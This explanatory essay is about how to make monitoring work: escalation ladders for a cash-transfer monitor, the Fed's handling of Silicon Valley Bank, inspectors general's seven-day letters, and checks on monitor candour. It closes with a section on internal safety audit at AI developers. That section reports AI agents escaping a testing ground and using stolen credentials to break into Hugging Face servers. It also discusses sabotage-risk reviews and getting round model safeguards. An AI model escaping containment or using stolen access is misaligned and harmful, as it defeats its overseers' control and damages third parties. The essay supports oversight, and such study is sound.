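The monitor in the cash-transfer programme finds the 600 apparent duplicates three weeks before the first payment. Suppose that 59% of them are real duplicates, as in the batch that the Philippine welfare department checked, though neither the monitor nor the manager knows this yet. Then 354 are duplicates, and the other 246 are separate families whom the programme should pay.

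In one version of events, the monitor tries to be as helpful as possible. She deletes the later entry in each pair and emails the manager a clean list. "I've removed the duplicates," she writes. "Please use this file for the first payment." He has a dozen other problems that week, so he uses it.

The programme saves $7,080 a month in duplicate payments, but it also stops paying 246 eligible families, who together lose $4,920 a month. Complaints reach the district offices in month three, and some families give up before anyone investigates.

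At the end of the year, the monitor has to report on whether the programme paid the right people, and the programme's worst mistake was hers. She may describe it frankly, but the donor can't be sure of that, and she has good reason to call it a problem with the identity numbers. When the donor asks the manager about the mistake, he can fairly reply that he used the list the donor's own monitor gave him. Although she meant well, the programme now lacks both a monitor who can judge the list and a manager who is responsible for it.

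In the other version, she sends only the warning, with the 600 pairs attached and a note that some may be separate families. The manager now has to decide what to do. He could pay everyone and sort out the duplicates later, but he may never recover the money. He could hold the second payment in every pair, but that would leave some poor families with nothing for a while. He would rather check every pair before payday, but his staff can visit only 20 households a day, so they would reach 300 in the three weeks he has.

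He decides to check as many as he can, hold the second payment for the rest, and pay any arrears once his staff have visited. On the same assumption, about 123 eligible families will wait up to three more weeks for their first $20. Another manager might have thought this too long and paid everyone. The monitor might have preferred that too, but she doesn't have to defend either choice. She records his decision, the date and his reason, which is that the ministry has struggled to recover overpayments before.

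He then mentions that the clerk who compiled the list will do the checking. She warns him again, in the same form, that the clerk would be checking his own work, that the ministry's rules require a second person, and that mistakes in the original list could survive. The manager sends staff from another district instead. If he had ignored her, she would have had to take the warning to someone more senior.

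A few months later, an auditor who was not involved earlier visits 60 of the 600 pairs, chosen at random. He also checks 200 households from the rest of the list, because matching identity numbers can't find a family that registered twice under different numbers. The monitor gives him her original file and the record of the manager's decision, but keeps her opinion of the result to herself until he has finished.

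She can now write candidly about the duplicates in her final report. If the manager's staff took eight weeks over the visits instead of six, she can criticise the delay, because she set neither the plan nor the timetable. She still has a small stake in the outcome, because a poor match would mean his staff had visited hundreds of households for nothing. So the donor should ask the auditor to judge the warning as well as the remedy.

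## Recording warnings and escalating those that are ignored

The programme manager answered both of the monitor's warnings. Another manager might have thanked her, promised to look into it and said nothing more. After a week she would have to guess whether he was still looking into it or had forgotten, and then decide whether to go over his head. Doing so would feel like an accusation, so she might well wait a few more days, and by then the first payment could have gone out.

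A monitor can avoid an awkward decision about escalation if she and the manager agree in advance what happens to a warning that nobody acts on. Each written warning carries its date, a deadline for the manager's answer and the name of the person who receives it next if he misses the deadline. The date shows how long the manager has known about the fault, which also helps a manager who fixed it quickly. The deadline lets the monitor treat silence as a refusal. Because the warning already names the next recipient, she doesn't have to choose whom to complain to, and the manager has less reason to take the escalation personally.

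The warning should also state what evidence will close it. For the 600 households, this could be a visit report for each pair. Otherwise the manager could tighten the matching rule until only 200 pairs showed up, and declare the problem mostly solved.

A private, informal conversation is often the kindest way to raise a fault with a manager. The monitor does no harm by writing it down the same day and sending the manager a copy.

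### A ladder with time limits

The table shows the steps for escalating a warning about the 600 apparent duplicates, which the monitor finds 21 days before the first payment. The warning goes to the next step only if the fault is unresolved.

| Day | Who receives the warning | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Programme manager | Correct the fault, or refuse and give a reason |
| 5 | Senior official at the ministry | Overrule the manager, or accept the risk in writing |
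| 10 | Donor | Hold back some or all of the money |
| 30 | National audit office | Investigate, and help to recover overpayments |
| 90 | Public | Read the warning and the replies, without personal data |

Suppose the ministry needs six days to take households off the payment file. That leaves 15 days for the three recipients who could stop the payment, or five days each. If each had 30 days instead, the warning would reach the donor on day 60. The ministry would have made two payments by then and could have overpaid by $24,000. The warning goes to the audit office and the public later because they can't stop the first payment, but they can make it harder for the ministry to ignore the next warning.

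Monitors can escalate a fault more slowly if it isn't tied to a payment date. For a missing signature, they might allow a month at each step and never need to go beyond the ministry.

The senior official may reasonably decide to accept some duplicates so that everyone is paid on time. That isn't ignoring the warning, but the donor should still see the decision, since it is the donor's money. The manager may also have good reasons for needing more time. He should have to ask the next person on the ladder for an extension, because the monitor would find it hard to keep refusing him.

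Some warnings should skip steps. If the monitor suspects the manager of theft, she should go straight to the donor, and a warning about a danger to life can't wait five days. The last step also suits some organisations better than others. For example, a regulator that announced a bank was short of cash could start the rush of withdrawals it was worried about.

Escalation fails if too many warnings reach the senior official. In the earlier example, a monitor learned of 70 faults a year in time for an early fix. If the manager missed the deadline for one in ten, the official would receive seven warnings a year, which is manageable. If the manager missed half of them, the official would receive 35 and would probably stop reading them carefully.

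### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

American bank supervisors already had written findings, ratings and a series of stronger measures to use when a bank failed to act, but they moved through these too slowly with Silicon Valley Bank.

The bank served mainly technology and life-science companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it invested them largely in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

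At that point the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about triple the number at similar banks, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. The Fed calls these findings "matters requiring attention" or, if they are more serious, "matters requiring immediate attention". It also published the date of each one. Fifteen had been open for more than a year, including seven for more than two years, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention, and five of those had been open for more than a year.

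However, a finding's age was a poor guide to its danger. The seven oldest findings concerned matters such as computer access, data protection and suppliers, which did not bring down the bank. Six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, were 16 months old. The only one about interest-rate risk was less than four months old. A supervisor who started with the oldest findings would have worked on the wrong problems first, so an escalation ladder needs to account for likely harm as well as time passed.

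The interest-rate finding was recent only because supervisors had held back from issuing it earlier. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they communicated them only as written advisories or verbal observations, so the bank had no formal finding to resolve.

#### What supervisors knew and did

On 1 December 2022, the team supervising the bank sent a memo to senior officials in San Francisco and Washington. The team identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession and reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. It also warned that the bank could face material losses if it had to sell securities to meet further withdrawals. In mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Fed's Board and cited the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

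The warning had therefore reached people with authority more than three months before the bank failed, but the memo did not require them to decide anything by a particular date. The cash-transfer ladder makes delay harder because the senior official has to either overrule the manager or accept the risk in writing.

After downgrading the bank in August 2022, the Fed and California's regulator also began to draft a stronger measure, a memorandum of understanding. This informal enforcement action would have required the bank to address its weaknesses. Several offices had to review the draft, and they delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add to it. Drafting and review took more than seven months, and the bank failed before anyone delivered the memorandum. The bank already had some reason to doubt threats of enforcement. In 2021, staff had told it to expect a similar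 memorandum about its technology, then dropped the plan because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

The bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 its managers changed their assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which removed the breach on paper without reducing the risk. A supervisor who had specified the evidence needed to close a warning about the breach could have refused to accept the new assumptions as a fix.

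#### Why they did not act harder

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review describe supervision that was "too deliberative" and relied on consensus. When a new team took over in 2021, the bank had just received a satisfactory rating. By that autumn the team was considering a downgrade, but the team and its superiors decided they lacked the evidence to overturn such a recent rating. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank also fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

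Nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had formal authority to change ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. Those staff also graded San Francisco's work, which gave its supervisors a reason to defer to them. In 2022 they rated its supervision of large banks "Strong".

The Federal Reserve noted that an earlier review by its inspector general, covering 35 failures of smaller banks between 2009 and 2011, had found that many examiners spotted the main risks but did not act in time. Examiners' deference to banks, which the Beim report described in 2009, evidently only partly explains these delays.

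Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later commissioned a new review from a consultancy, Starling, and presented its preliminary findings in September 2026. Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports that staff had identified the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 but believed that doing nothing was safer than risking a wrong decision. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already published a letter to Bowman alleging that the firm she hired had a significant conflict of interest. Both reviews found that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses long before the bank failed, but they differ more over the cause. The 2023 review partly blamed the Fed's own move towards lighter supervision after 2018.

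The warning that mattered is easy to see in hindsight. Supervisors may have waited just as long at other banks without harm, and the Fed's reviewers conceded that a single failure is a weak basis for dividing up the blame. Earlier escalation might not have saved this bank, but the supervisors would have found out in 2022 whether its managers were willing to change.

### How the Fed has changed its findings since 2025

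The Fed issued new principles for its examiners in late 2025 and expanded them in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) told examiners to issue a finding on safety and soundness only if a deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would, if left alone, create "a significant probability of significant harm". Anything less serious becomes a supervisory observation, which the bank does not have to resolve.

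This could repeat the mistake with Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk, which supervisors raised informally for years. But Guynn and Williams also tell examiners to escalate any material financial risk that their existing tools don't address, and require only enough evidence to make an estimate of harm plausible. One test of significant harm is whether a loss would leave a bank less than well capitalised at market values, which seems to fit the kind of losses Silicon Valley Bank was carrying. The new standard would probably have produced fewer findings about the bank's technology, but an earlier finding about interest rates would have depended on how willing examiners were to estimate the harm.

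In February 2026 the Fed began to review all its outstanding findings on safety and soundness. The Fed's *Supervisory Developments* reports that supervisors closed some because the bank had already fixed the problem, and closed or downgraded others because they didn't meet the new standard. Open findings at large institutions had fallen in the second half of 2025, to 457 at the end of the year. A shorter list makes a serious old warning easier to see, but the fall doesn't show that banks have become safer, because the Fed has changed what counts as a finding. Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* reports that some Fed governors, including Bowman's predecessor Michael Barr, have warned that relaxing supervision could weaken oversight of the largest banks.

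Bowman argues that supervisors focused on the wrong problems at Silicon Valley Bank. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings issued to the bank since 2019 had addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks. The Fed's own list seems to contradict this, since it includes six findings on liquidity and one on interest-rate models. Her argument is stronger if she means that the findings dealt mostly with the bank's plans, tests and models, and did not directly challenge its reliance on uninsured deposits and long-term securities.

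The Fed has also changed how it closes findings. Examiners now rely on the bank's internal audit function to confirm a repair, unless that function is unsatisfactory or has not checked it. They no longer wait to see whether the repair lasts, and if it doesn't, they issue a new finding. Under these rules, examiners might have accepted the word of Silicon Valley Bank's auditors until May 2022, when supervisors issued a finding about its internal audit that would have triggered the exception. Closing a warning promptly is fair to a manager who has done the work, but the new finding should carry the date of the old one so that a fault that returns every six months isn't mistaken for a recent problem.

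Other changes concern who has to act. Yeni Safak reports that examination teams now escalate their concerns in monthly reports. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes a plan to organise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader. This addresses the confusion over authority that both reviews identified. The December 2022 memo also reached senior officials, so a monthly report will help only if the leader has to answer it.

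Examiners also need to believe they can escalate safely. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several unnamed people who said supervisors had sidelined some examiners, or taken them off the job, after banks complained to Bowman. If so, examiners have a new reason to think it is safer not to escalate.

### The seven-day letter

Most US inspectors general can require the head of their agency to pass a serious warning to Congress. An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must send the report, unaltered, to Congress within seven calendar days. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) shows that this duty covers all but two of the 70 inspectors general established by law.

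The agency head can't legally hold back the report or soften it, but has a week to start correcting the problem before legislators ask about it.

Inspectors general have rarely used the seven-day letter. Federal News Network's *Issa seeks closer relationship between IGs, Congress* (2012) cites a GAO finding that only one issued such a letter in the three years from fiscal 2008, and that none did between 1990 and mid-1998. When Congress asked the transportation department's inspector general, the office replied that it had never issued one (DOT OIG, *Letter to Chairman Issa Regarding Use of the Seven-Day Letter*, 2012). These figures are old, and practice may have changed since.

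The letter may be rarely used because it works as a threat. Darrell Issa, who then chaired the House oversight committee, wrote that inspectors general often keep it as a last resort "to leverage agency leadership into taking action". An agency head who fixes the problem to avoid the letter has responded as the law intended. But a threat that works in private can also leave Congress uninformed. Issa wrote this after legislators learned of an investigation into a lavish $800,000 conference in Las Vegas only when the investigation was almost a year old and the media had found out.

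Inspectors general also have more routine ways to inform Congress, so they may have given many warnings even if they sent few seven-day letters. They report twice a year, and most must publish an audit within three days of giving the final version to the agency.

The wording of the law may discourage inspectors general from sending the seven-day letter, because they have to call the agency's problems serious or flagrant and then go on working with the people responsible for them. The monitor in the cash-transfer programme only has to show that a deadline has passed. Her escalation steps are too slow for an emergency, though, so she could have a version of the seven-day letter as well. It would be safer for her to send the donor a copy herself, because the American procedure relies on the agency head to forward the report.

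### Whether a known route outside makes managers secretive

A manager who knows that his answers could reach the donor, the audit office and eventually the public may tell the monitor nothing. A New York Fed examiner similarly worried that tough questions would discourage Goldman Sachs from disclosing information.

The earlier example of the manager's choice can help test this objection. He gained 10 from getting help with a fault, lost 30 if the monitor reported it against him, and lost 3 on average by hiding it.

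Suppose he now knows the escalation ladder. The donor is lenient about faults that he raises and fixes on time, so he loses 5 for each instead of 30. If he expects to meet the deadline nine times out of ten, speaking up leaves him with 10 − (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 30) = 2.5. He does better by telling the monitor, even though he knows the warning can be escalated outside the organisation.

With these invented numbers, he would keep speaking up as long as he expected to meet at least 68% of the deadlines. Below that, he would go back to hiding faults. Deadlines that are too tight can therefore make a manager secretive, so the monitor should ask him what he can realistically do before she sets them.

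The objection holds for faults he can't or won't fix. If he has put a cousin on the payroll, for example, speaking up leaves him with 10 − 30 = −20, so no version of the ladder will persuade him to mention it.

Telling the manager about the outside route from the start may make him less open with the monitor at first, but keeping it secret until she needs it is likely to damage trust more. The first time she used it, he and everyone he talked to would learn that anything he had told her in confidence might have gone outside. They would then have to guess what was safe to tell her, and would probably become less willing to report even faults unrelated to the original dispute.

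The Fed's new principles follow similar reasoning. If a bank identifies a deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally record an observation instead of a finding. A bank could abuse this leniency by reporting a problem only just before an examiner arrived, so the date on which it first knew of the problem matters here too. The principles also require the criticisms in the written report to match those that examiners raised at the final meeting.

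Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, sets out the escalation route in advance in its Integrity Pacts, including those for contracts that the European Union helps to fund. The public authority awarding a contract and the companies bidding for it sign an agreement to avoid corruption and accept an independent monitor. The monitor reports any irregularity to the authority first, then to outsiders if the authority doesn't act. Companies know this before they bid, so those that object can decide not to bid. The authorities that agree to a pact may be those with the least to hide, so it is difficult to tell how the same route would work with a reluctant authority.

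The cash-transfer monitor should show the manager the escalation ladder at their first meeting, before there is a fault to argue about. Whenever she escalates a warning, she should copy him in and include his reply in his own words. The senior official can then see that the manager can arrange only 20 household visits a day, and may give him more staff.

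## Checking whether embedded monitors still report candidly

The escalation ladder applies only to warnings the monitor has written down, so it can't help with faults that she overlooks or decides not to mention. Suppose her report at the end of the first year lists two minor faults. The programme may be running well, she may be missing faults, or she may be leaving out or understating faults she has found. The donor would read the same report in all three cases.

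State inspectors check American nursing homes against federal standards. According to GAO's *Nursing Home Quality*, they cited 20% of homes for actual harm to residents or worse in the 18 months to January 2002, down from 29% in an earlier period. Care might have improved, or inspectors might have become less strict, so GAO looked at homes that federal staff had inspected again. Federal and state inspectors disagreed less often than before, so GAO considered the improvement "potentially real", although some state inspectors were still understating harm.

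In some states, a fall in citations was weaker evidence that nursing homes had improved. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) examined five large states where citations for serious faults had fallen significantly. Federal inspectors repeated some of the states' inspections, and in 8% to 33% of these they found serious faults that the state had missed.

A donor can narrow down the explanation by having someone repeat a sample of the monitor's inspections, rotating examiners through the same organisation, comparing the monitor's private log of warnings with her published report, and asking monitors in confidence whether anyone has pressured them.

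### Repeating a random sample of inspections

In Gujarat, back-checks revealed how many plants the auditors had wrongly passed. The donor should choose the sites for back-checks at random, because the monitor could otherwise suggest ones she knows are in order. Neither she nor the programme manager should know the choice in advance, and the second inspector should record his results before he sees hers.

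Suppose the monitor passed 400 payment sites last year. A second inspector visits a random 30 of them and finds that 3 have faults she should have reported. The best estimate is that 10% of the 400 sites are faulty, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. A sample of 30 would contain three or more faulty sites only 2.5% of the time at the lower rate, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time at the upper rate. The true number of faulty sites could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 108, so the donor can't tell whether the problem is small or serious.

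If the inspector finds no faults, the donor can rule out fault rates above roughly 10%. At a rate of 10%, the chance that all 30 sites would be sound is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At a rate of 5%, it is about 21%, so there could easily be 20 faulty sites in the programme even if the sample is clean. The inspector would need about 60 clean sites to rule out rates above 5%, and about 150 to rule out rates above 2%. If he costs $400 a day and visits two sites a day, 30 sites cost $6,000 and 150 cost $30,000. The larger sample would use almost half of the $63,600 left in the programme's monitoring budget.

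Small samples are also unreliable for ranking monitors. If a donor checks 30 sites for each of two equally good monitors and finds three faults in total, all three will be at the same monitor's sites about a quarter of the time, just by chance.

A back-check can suggest why the monitor missed or understated a fault. GAO distinguishes between inspectors who don't cite a fault at all and those who cite it at too low a level. If the monitor recorded a fault but called it minor, she detected it but either misjudged how serious it was or softened her report. GAO also describes federal staff accompanying state inspectors on some routine inspections. An inspector who finds many faults when someone is watching but few when alone has the skill, so the donor should look into her effort or candour. One who misses them in both cases probably needs training.

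The second inspector can be wrong too. If he mistakenly reports a fault at 5% of sound sites, he will make one or two false reports in 30 visits, which could account for half of the three faults in the example. The monitor should therefore see his evidence and reply before the donor counts a fault against her. Conditions may also change between the two visits, so he should visit soon after she does.

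The second inspector should vary the items he checks, because a monitor who knows which ones they are can be careful about those and lenient about the rest. The manager can prepare for a visit if he can guess when it will happen. California Healthline's *Nursing Home Violations Often Underreported, GAO Report Finds* quotes GAO's warning that predictable inspections allow nursing homes "to conceal problems if they so desire".

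### Having examiners take turns

If two examiners take turns visiting the same organisation for several years and their conclusions consistently differ, the difference probably comes from the examiners. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this idea in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare federal and state bank supervisors in the United States.

A 1994 law intended to reduce red tape led federal and state examiners to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or from the FDIC, which insures deposits. Both federal and state examiners rate banks on the same scale, CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. The name stands for its six components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

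Banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and the charter determines who supervises them. Weak banks might choose lenient supervisors, so a simple comparison of ratings could be misleading. Because the rotation follows a schedule set in advance, the researchers could instead compare the ratings that different examiners gave the same bank. There is no reason for a bank's health to decline whenever a federal examiner is due.

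In the April 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues analysed about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal ratings averaged 0.095 points worse than state ratings, as if federal examiners had marked about one bank in ten a full grade lower. The gap is about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's rating over time. It appeared in all six components of the rating and was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

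| Change in rating | Share by federal examiners | Share by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |

The average rating therefore worsened after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones. The real gap between federal and state ratings may be larger, because some banks began to adjust their figures, including those for expenses and bad loans, in the six months before federal examiners arrived. These adjustments would have made the federal ratings look less harsh.

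#### Who was right about the banks

The gap shows that a bank's rating depended partly on who examined it, but this could be because state examiners were too lenient or because federal examiners were too strict. Some evidence points to leniency. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed. Banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised that likelihood by 40%. But a problem bank is one that supervisors rate 4 or 5, so this outcome, like the gap, depends partly on their judgement.

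Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to have a federal examiner early in the crisis, and supervisors were then too stretched to change their priorities. These banks recognised more losses and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%. When they failed, they closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. This suggests that lenient supervision had left some losses hidden. But strictly supervised banks also lent less, so strictness had a downside even when it was accurate.

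The association of state bank supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected to an early draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*. It said the draft assumed that a harsher rating must be correct, and argued that state examiners understand local conditions better. It also said that federal and state supervisors discuss their findings and final ratings whoever leads an examination, so their judgements are not independent. The association was defending its own members, but this last point is a fair criticism of any attempt to attribute a rating to one agency. It is less convincing as an explanation of the gap between federal and state ratings, because examiners who confer should give more similar ratings.

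Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap was about 50% wider when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state examiners went easier on banks when local jobs were at risk. The gap was smaller in states with more experienced examiners. The researchers found no evidence that corruption or the hope of a job in banking made state examiners lenient. A monitor in the cash-transfer programme could likewise soften her report without any corrupt motive, if she feared that the donor would respond by cutting off payments to poor families.

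#### Differences between individual examiners

Some differences in judgement come from the individual examiner. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that bank examiners disagree about the same case, partly because they weigh the same issues differently. Yet their discretionary judgements predicted a bank's later decline better than a simple model using only hard data. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) report that a benchmark based on observable facts explains 70–80% of the variation in ratings, and that examiners depart from it more when they have greater access to private information. They also found lasting differences in strictness unrelated to such access.

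An embedded monitor knows much that a visitor doesn't, so the two may disagree for good reasons. When a visitor rates a district more harshly, the donor should ask both for their evidence before deciding that the monitor is lenient. A pattern across many districts is more informative than one disagreement, and comparing the monitor's ratings with those of several visitors is better still, because any one visitor may be strict.

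Alternation can also weaken oversight. Before the rotation began, federal and state supervisors both oversaw the banks all the time. Afterwards, the banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as more lenient supervision, since the tougher examiner now came only half as often. A donor that wants to compare monitors should therefore add a second examiner rather than halve the first one's visits.

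Columbia SIPA (2026) noted in a discussion of this research that the rotation stops for troubled banks. The comparison is therefore least informative about the organisations where candour matters most. An organisation that knows the schedule can also tidy up before the stricter examiner arrives, and examiners can agree on their ratings in advance.

The cash-transfer programme could avoid some of these problems by using the three-month overlap between the departing and incoming monitors. In the first two weeks, before the new monitor reads the old reports, both could rate the same ten districts separately and send their ratings to the donor before discussing them. Knowing about the exercise in advance might make the departing monitor stricter than usual, so the donor should also compare her new ratings with those she gave the same districts a few months earlier.

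### Comparing the private log with the published report

Rotating examiners can reveal that a monitor is lenient, but not whether she knew about the faults her report omits. Her private log of warnings can help show whether she did. Suppose the log contains 40 warnings at the end of the year. The manager has fixed 30 of the faults, 10 are still open, and the published report mentions 4.

The monitor may not be hiding anything, since she and the donor may have agreed to leave out faults that the manager fixed before they did any harm. But the report omits at least six open faults, and more if any of its four published warnings concern faults the manager has already fixed.

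The second reader from outside the ministry, who already compares the monitor's notes with her drafts, should ask:

- who decided to leave out the six, and whether an earlier draft included them;
- whether they are more serious than the four in the report;
- when the monitor first raised each one;
- what evidence closed the other 30 warnings, and whether any of those faults did harm first;
- whether the report tells readers how many warnings there were in total.

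Some of the six omissions may be innocent. Perhaps two of the warnings repeat a fault that the report already describes, one turned out to be mistaken, and one dates from the week before publication, which would leave the donor with only two omissions to worry about. The last question matters even if every omission is reasonable, because someone who reads about four faults may assume that there were only four. A sentence saying that the monitor gave 40 warnings, of which 10 remain open, would prevent this without embarrassing the manager over faults he has fixed.

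The log can also help explain the three faulty sites from the back-check. If the monitor logged a fault at one of them but passed the site anyway, she knew about the fault, and the donor should ask why she left it out. If the log has no entry for the site, she either missed the fault or chose not to write it down.

That uncertainty is the main weakness of the log. A monitor who wants to protect the manager can warn him informally, much as supervisors did for years about Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate risk. She can combine five serious faults into one entry, or close a warning because the manager says it is resolved. She could also pad the log with trivial warnings to look vigilant, although her report would then seem to omit more. The donor can prevent later editing by having the system date each entry and keep the original wording. The donor should also avoid treating every omission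 as misconduct, because the monitor would probably respond by logging less.

### Asking monitors about pressure

If a fault appears in neither the log nor the report, the monitor may be the only person who knows whether she saw it. A confidential survey lets her say so without accusing anyone by name. It can also reveal pressure that never appears in the files, such as the undue pressure Boeing's certification staff reported.

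GAO sent questionnaires to all eligible state nursing-home inspectors and to the directors of the state agencies to find out why inspectors understated serious faults. The causes it identified included staff shortages, inexperience, poor inspection methods and outside pressure from groups such as the nursing-home industry, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *GAO looks into why nursing home evals are flawed* (2010). Repeat inspections had shown that state inspectors were missing faults, but could not have shown all of these causes.

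The response rate was 98% among directors but 61% among inspectors. Suppose a similar survey also got replies from 61% of inspectors, and 20% of those who replied said someone had pressed them to drop a finding. The true figure for all inspectors would be about 12% if none of the others had been pressed, and about 51% if all of them had. Inspectors under pressure may be afraid to answer, or especially keen to, so the donor can't assume that those who didn't reply resemble those who did.

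Asking monitors about specific events is more useful than asking whether they feel independent, because few would admit that they don't. The survey could ask whether anyone has asked them to remove or soften a finding in the past six months, who asked, and how the monitor responded. The response matters because a monitor may publish the finding despite the pressure.

A survey won't detect a monitor who has come to trust the manager too much, because she feels no pressure. It also can't show that a complaint is true. A monitor whose contract is about to end may exaggerate, and a manager who sees the questions in advance may encourage reassuring answers. If the donor punishes programmes whose monitors report pressure, managers will want to know who complained.

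Confidentiality is almost impossible in a programme with only one monitor. The donor could include her in a survey of monitors from many programmes, have an outside body run it, and publish results only for groups of at least ten. That body could also interview her a few months after she leaves, when she no longer needs the manager's cooperation. She may still want a job at the ministry, so the interviewing body should promise not to attach her name to any answers it passes on.

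## Setting up internal safety audit at an AI developer

A donor can check a monitor from outside the programme, but an AI developer checking its own safety work has only its board of directors, which learns most of what it knows from the company's managers. An internal audit function can give the board independent evidence, provided that the auditors don't build the safeguards they examine and managers can't remove them for an unwelcome finding.

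### Separating builders, risk reviewers and auditors

Suppose a developer wants its staff to start using a new model. Engineers build the safeguards, such as software that monitors the model and raises an alarm. A risk team writes the policy on how good that software must be, and advises managers on whether the model is ready. Internal auditors then check whether the software works and whether the risk team followed its own policy, and they report to the board. Banks and other large companies have long divided the work this way, and call it the three lines model.

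The risk team didn't write the software, but it would face a self-review threat if it audited a launch it had approved. Auditors would face the same threat if they reviewed policy they had drafted because the risk team was understaffed.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues set out the choices facing a developer that wants one. They credit Schuett (2024) with being among the first to argue that internal audit could cover risks in how a developer is run, which tests of its models would miss. Schuett also warned that audits might slow releases and would need very specialised skills, and that auditors might struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

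The last problem is hard to solve with a reporting line, because reporting to the board helps only if the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Altman rejoined the board the following March after an investigation that, according to the Washington Post, gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators. A weak board may sympathise with an auditor's finding about the chief executive's favourite project but be unable to act on it.

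A board committee should at least hire the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. It should also meet the auditors without managers in the room.

### What developers have now

Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that most outside checks on AI developers were narrow. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested particular models, and other firms certified the developers' information security. The researchers saw little evidence that anyone was checking how the companies were governed or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. These checks also largely left out the use of powerful models inside a company before release.

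That gap has looked worse since July 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing ground. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. A check that began only when a model went on sale would have come too late.

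OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, a Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, all with some responsibility for overseeing safety. Such a committee is not an internal audit function, however senior its members are. If it reads only what the safety teams prepare for it, it will not learn about anything they leave out.

OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which both assessed the extreme risks its models might pose and developed measures to prevent or contain them. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has now spread this work among existing groups, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Its president, Greg Brockman, said this would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for closing its Superalignment team, which worked on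 controlling future systems.

Integration helps because safety staff who sit with engineers can warn them early. But the people assessing a model then work more closely with the people building it, so the company has a greater need for auditors who neither assess nor build models.

Anthropic's staff analysed the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and METR, an outside organisation, then reviewed the analysis. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed set of assumptions, and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence directly. The review therefore depended on the accuracy of answers from the company that wrote the analysis. An internal auditor with the right clearance could have compared those answers with the evidence.

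### Choosing what to audit

An internal auditor could examine the models, the systems around them, or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues compare these choices as follows.

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Do tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do? | Fast | High | High |
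| Surrounding systems | Does the monitoring software raise an alarm, and does anyone respond? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but their reasoning is plausible. Findings about a model go out of date quickly because people keep inventing new ways to get round its safeguards. Decision-making rules change less often, and auditors can examine them through interviews and documents.

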